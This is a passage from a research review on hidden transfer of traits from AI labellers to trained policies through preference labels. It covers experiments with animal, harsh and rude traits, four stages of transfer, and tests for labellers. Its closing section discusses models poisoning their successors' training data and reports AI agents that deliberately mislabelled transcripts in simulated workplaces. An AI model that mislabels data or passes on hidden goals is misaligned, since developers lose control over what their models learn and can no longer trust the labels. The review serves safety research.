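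In the second round, the trained policies wrote new continuations and the labeller compared those. When the policies learned by imitating the chosen continuations, the differences grew from 1.2–2.3 points to 1.9–3.7. With DPO, the differences shrank for all three animals, although the abstract of *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* reports that the traits strengthen over repeated rounds.

DPO hardly changed the policy's preference for pandas, although the researchers had picked animals for which the labeller already had a measurable preference. Each labeller had its largest effect on its own animal only in a variant where it saw the prompt "Produce numbers" instead of the original request. The error bars reflect differences between the 50 questions, not between repeated training runs, so they may understate the uncertainty.

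### When the labeller's whole score is the reward

Developers don't normally subtract a neutral labeller's scores, because they would have to know which preference to look for. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) skipped this step and used the labeller's full score as the reward in a standard form of reinforcement learning. The policy wrote eight responses to each prompt, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average.

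The policies were Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B. Each wrote lists of invented words or decimal numbers, and each list's score was the log-probability the labeller assigned to it. The labeller was the policy's own starting model, with either an instruction or a little fine-tuning to make it prefer one animal. There were 48 designs, which combined two policies, two ways of creating the preference, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals.

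Training changes a policy's preferences for many reasons, so Kim and Choi always compared two runs. Both started from the same weights, but one had a labeller that loved sloths, for example, and the other had a labeller that loved lemurs. Let $B$ be the average log-probability that a trained policy gives to "sloth" as its favourite animal, minus the same figure for "lemur". Because the starting weights are identical, the measure of transfer reduces to

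$$S=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(B_{\mathrm{sloth\ labeller}}-B_{\mathrm{lemur\ labeller}}\right).$$

Two designs were excluded because the policy wrote too few valid lists. Of the other 46 designs, 17 showed transfer at a 5% false-discovery rate, so about one of the 17 at most is likely to be a false alarm. An eighteenth narrowly missed that level but met the looser 10% standard Kim and Choi had set. In all 18, the policy moved towards its labeller's animal.

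The effect was very small. Across the 18 designs, $S$ averaged about 0.035, which changes the relative likelihood of the two names by a factor of $e^{2S}\approx1.07$. If one trained policy gave the two animals equal probability, the split in the other would be about 51.7% to 48.3% in favour of its labeller's animal. Chance differences between runs were much larger than the effect, so detecting it took many runs, and each of the 18 results uses at least 16 pairs of runs.

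A further experiment gives good evidence that the labeller's preference caused the transfer. Kim and Choi split the reward into the average of the two labellers' scores and the difference between them. The difference accounted for only a few per cent of the variation in the reward. When they trained only on the average, the transfer disappeared in both designs they tested, although the policies changed about as much overall as before.

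### Four stages that can each fail

Kim and Choi divide the process into four stages to explain why transfer appeared in some designs and not in others.

*Emission* means that the labeller's preference affects its scores. This happened in 45 of the 46 designs. With invented words, labellers gave higher scores to lists that shared letters with their animal's name. With numbers, labellers favoured slightly larger or smaller ones depending on their animal, but the direction was unrelated to the animal's real size.

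*Absorption* means that the lists the preference favours are also lists that move the policy towards the animal. For a small first training step of size $\eta$,

$$\Delta S\approx\eta\sum_i d(y_i)\,k(y_i).$$

Here $d(y_i)$ is half the difference between the two labellers' standardised scores for list $y_i$, and $k(y_i)$ measures how much the policy shifts towards "sloth" when that list becomes more probable. Suppose $d$ is 0.1 for one list and −0.1 for another, and $k$ is 2 for the first and 1 for the second. The sum of $d(y_i)k(y_i)$ is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, so the policy moves towards sloths. If the values of $k$ were swapped, the sum would be −0.1 and the sloth-loving labeller would push the policy towards lemurs.

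That reversal occurred in one design, in which Kim and Choi fine-tuned several labellers to have the same preference, changing only the random seed. One pair of labellers had strongly positive absorption and moved the policy towards their animals ($S=0.092$). Another pair had strongly negative absorption and moved it away from theirs ($S=-0.093$). A developer who creates a preference in a labeller therefore can't assume that the policy will acquire it.

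*Transfer* is the accumulation of these small pushes over 80 training steps. Because the policy changes as it trains, a list that moved it towards sloths at the start may later have no effect or the opposite one. Absorption before training therefore gives some indication of which designs will show transfer (correlation about 0.5), but it can't predict the result of a single run.

*Behaviour* means the shift reaches the policy's answers. A policy can become more likely to write "sloth" in the middle of a sentence without becoming more likely to begin an answer with "Sloth". Kim and Choi sampled answers in 12 designs. In two of them, the policy chose its labeller's animal more often, but by less than one percentage point. Neither increase was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

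It is also doubtful that the policy acquired the labeller's *love* of the animal. When Kim and Choi changed "You love" to "You hate" in the labeller's instruction, policies still moved towards the named animal in three of six designs. In another test, both labellers' instructions named both animals. For example, one labeller was told "You like sloths. You dislike lemurs." and the other was told the reverse. The labellers' scores then differed far less, and Kim and Choi found no clear transfer. Much of the effect seems to come from naming the animal in the labeller's prompt, whatever attitude the prompt expresses towards it.

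### Labellers with different weights

Replacing the labeller with a model from another family largely removed the effect. Kim and Choi had the small Qwen model score the Llama policy's lists and the small Llama model score the Qwen policy's. The animal preference still affected the labellers' scores in 45 of the 46 designs, but none showed transfer by the earlier standard. The average $S$ across all 46, with more weight on the more precise results, fell from 0.016 to 0.002, a value too small to distinguish from zero.

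Both labellers had preferences, but they favoured different lists. For a given animal, the other family's labeller changed its scores in a way that was almost unrelated to how the policy's own model changed them. The small overlap came mostly from the letters in the animals' names, which a model from any family can pick up.

A larger model from the policy's own family didn't pass on the preference either. Kim and Choi tested two labellers with 8 billion parameters, one from each family, on eight designs that had shown transfer. None of the 16 combinations showed clear transfer. The average $S$ was −0.007 with the labeller from the policy's family and 0.012 with the other, compared with 0.041 for the policy's own model on the same runs. The 0.041 is probably somewhat too high, because Kim and Choi chose these designs for their positive results, but this selection can't explain the similar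 drop across all 46.

Belonging to the same model family is therefore a poor guide to this risk. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-1.7B share a developer and an architecture, but they have different weights. The main concern is a labeller that shares the policy's base model, although it isn't known how much separate training would remove the effect. Kim and Choi's fine-tuned labellers were trained on only 400 examples, far fewer than a developer would use to turn a base model into a judge.

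### Rude and harsh labellers

Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with traits that a developer would have more reason to worry about. They told one labeller to love being harsh and gave its counterpart the same instruction with "gentle" instead. The other pairs were rude and polite, and persuasive and neutral. The policies still wrote only invented words or numbers. Kim and Choi then measured how likely each policy was to describe its own manner with one adjective or the other.

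By the end of training, six of the 12 designs showed clear shifts, four toward the labeller's trait and two away from it. The largest shift was in the Qwen policy trained with the harsh labeller. Compared with the policy trained with the gentle labeller, it became more likely to describe itself as harsh, by almost as much as the typical variation between pairs of runs. The shifts corresponded to changes of at most one percentage point in which description a policy would choose.

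These tests measured how the policies described themselves, not whether they were ruder to users. The instructions also differed only in the adjective, so the presence of the word "harsh" may explain part of the result, as probably happened with animals.

Kim and Choi suggest testing a labeller before training. The developer would give it a series of traits and their opposites, measure how each changes its scores, and check whether those changes would move this particular policy. In the 12 designs, the method identified the three that never showed transfer and correctly predicted which way the other nine first moved. But it can only find traits the developer thinks to test, and it didn't reliably predict where the policy would end up.

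### How much this matters for ordinary labels

Both experiments used small models and meaningless text. They also scored responses by log-probability, whereas most labellers are asked which response is better. Magistrali and colleagues came closer to normal practice by asking the labeller to choose between two continuations according to its "inner preferences" and averaging over both orders of the continuations.

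When the labeller was the ordinary model instructed to love cats, lions or pandas, its labels pushed the policy away from that animal. The policy trained on the original labels showed a stronger preference for the animal than the policy trained on reversed labels on 0% of the questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. Labellers fine-tuned to love the animal did better for lions and pandas, but still failed for cats. The labels therefore affected the policies but did not reliably pass on the preference.

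A written verdict might lose the signal because it is coarse, but a developer who uses the labeller's probabilities for each possible verdict, as Lee and colleagues did, would keep more of it. Comparing responses instead of scoring them may not remove the signal either. When Kim and Choi replaced each group's eight scores with ranks, transfer was about as strong in the two designs they tested.

The risk also requires the labeller to differ from the policy. If the labeller is an exact copy with no special instruction, any hidden trait it has is already in the policy. Training might strengthen that trait, but it can't introduce it. A more worrying case is a labeller that shares the policy's base model but has a different prompt or fine-tuning. For example, a developer might train a bad habit out of a policy and then label with an older checkpoint that still has it.

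An unrelated labeller would probably block most of this hidden transfer, but it would still pass on the preferences it openly applies. If a labeller from another company prefers harsh replies to gentle ones, and the policy writes both, the labels will teach the policy to be harsh regardless of how the two models' weights are related. People can find such a preference more easily because they can see the difference between the chosen and rejected replies, whereas they could not find any reference to cats by reading Magistrali and colleagues' number lists.

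### A model that labels for its successor

Developers often use an existing model to help train the next one, so a model with bad goals could pass them on. It might do this deliberately, by choosing labels that favour its goals, or accidentally, through the kind of link described above.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that AI agents in simulated workplaces deliberately mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. The researchers had searched for scenarios that would produce such failures, so their results don't show how often a model would do this in real use.

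Anthropic's risk reports cover a broader version of the problem. According to a review by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, the report on Claude Opus 4.6 covered eight ways a model could cause serious harm through sabotage, including "Poisoning the training data of future models". The later report on Claude Mythos Preview includes the same category.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk from misaligned autonomous actions "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the blog ai.rud.is (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Both ratings cover misalignment risk as a whole and don't isolate the risk from preference labels.

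If Kim and Choi's results hold for larger models, hidden transfer to a successor would depend on how the developer builds it. A successor with a newly trained base would have different weights from its labeller, so little would probably transfer through accidental links. Hidden transfer would be more likely if the successor continued from the older model's weights. Moonshot's K2.5, for instance, began as a checkpoint from K2's pretraining, and K2 checked some of K2.5's answers during training. But K2 only judged whether answers to visual puzzles were correct, which leaves much less room for a hidden preference than choosing between two good replies.
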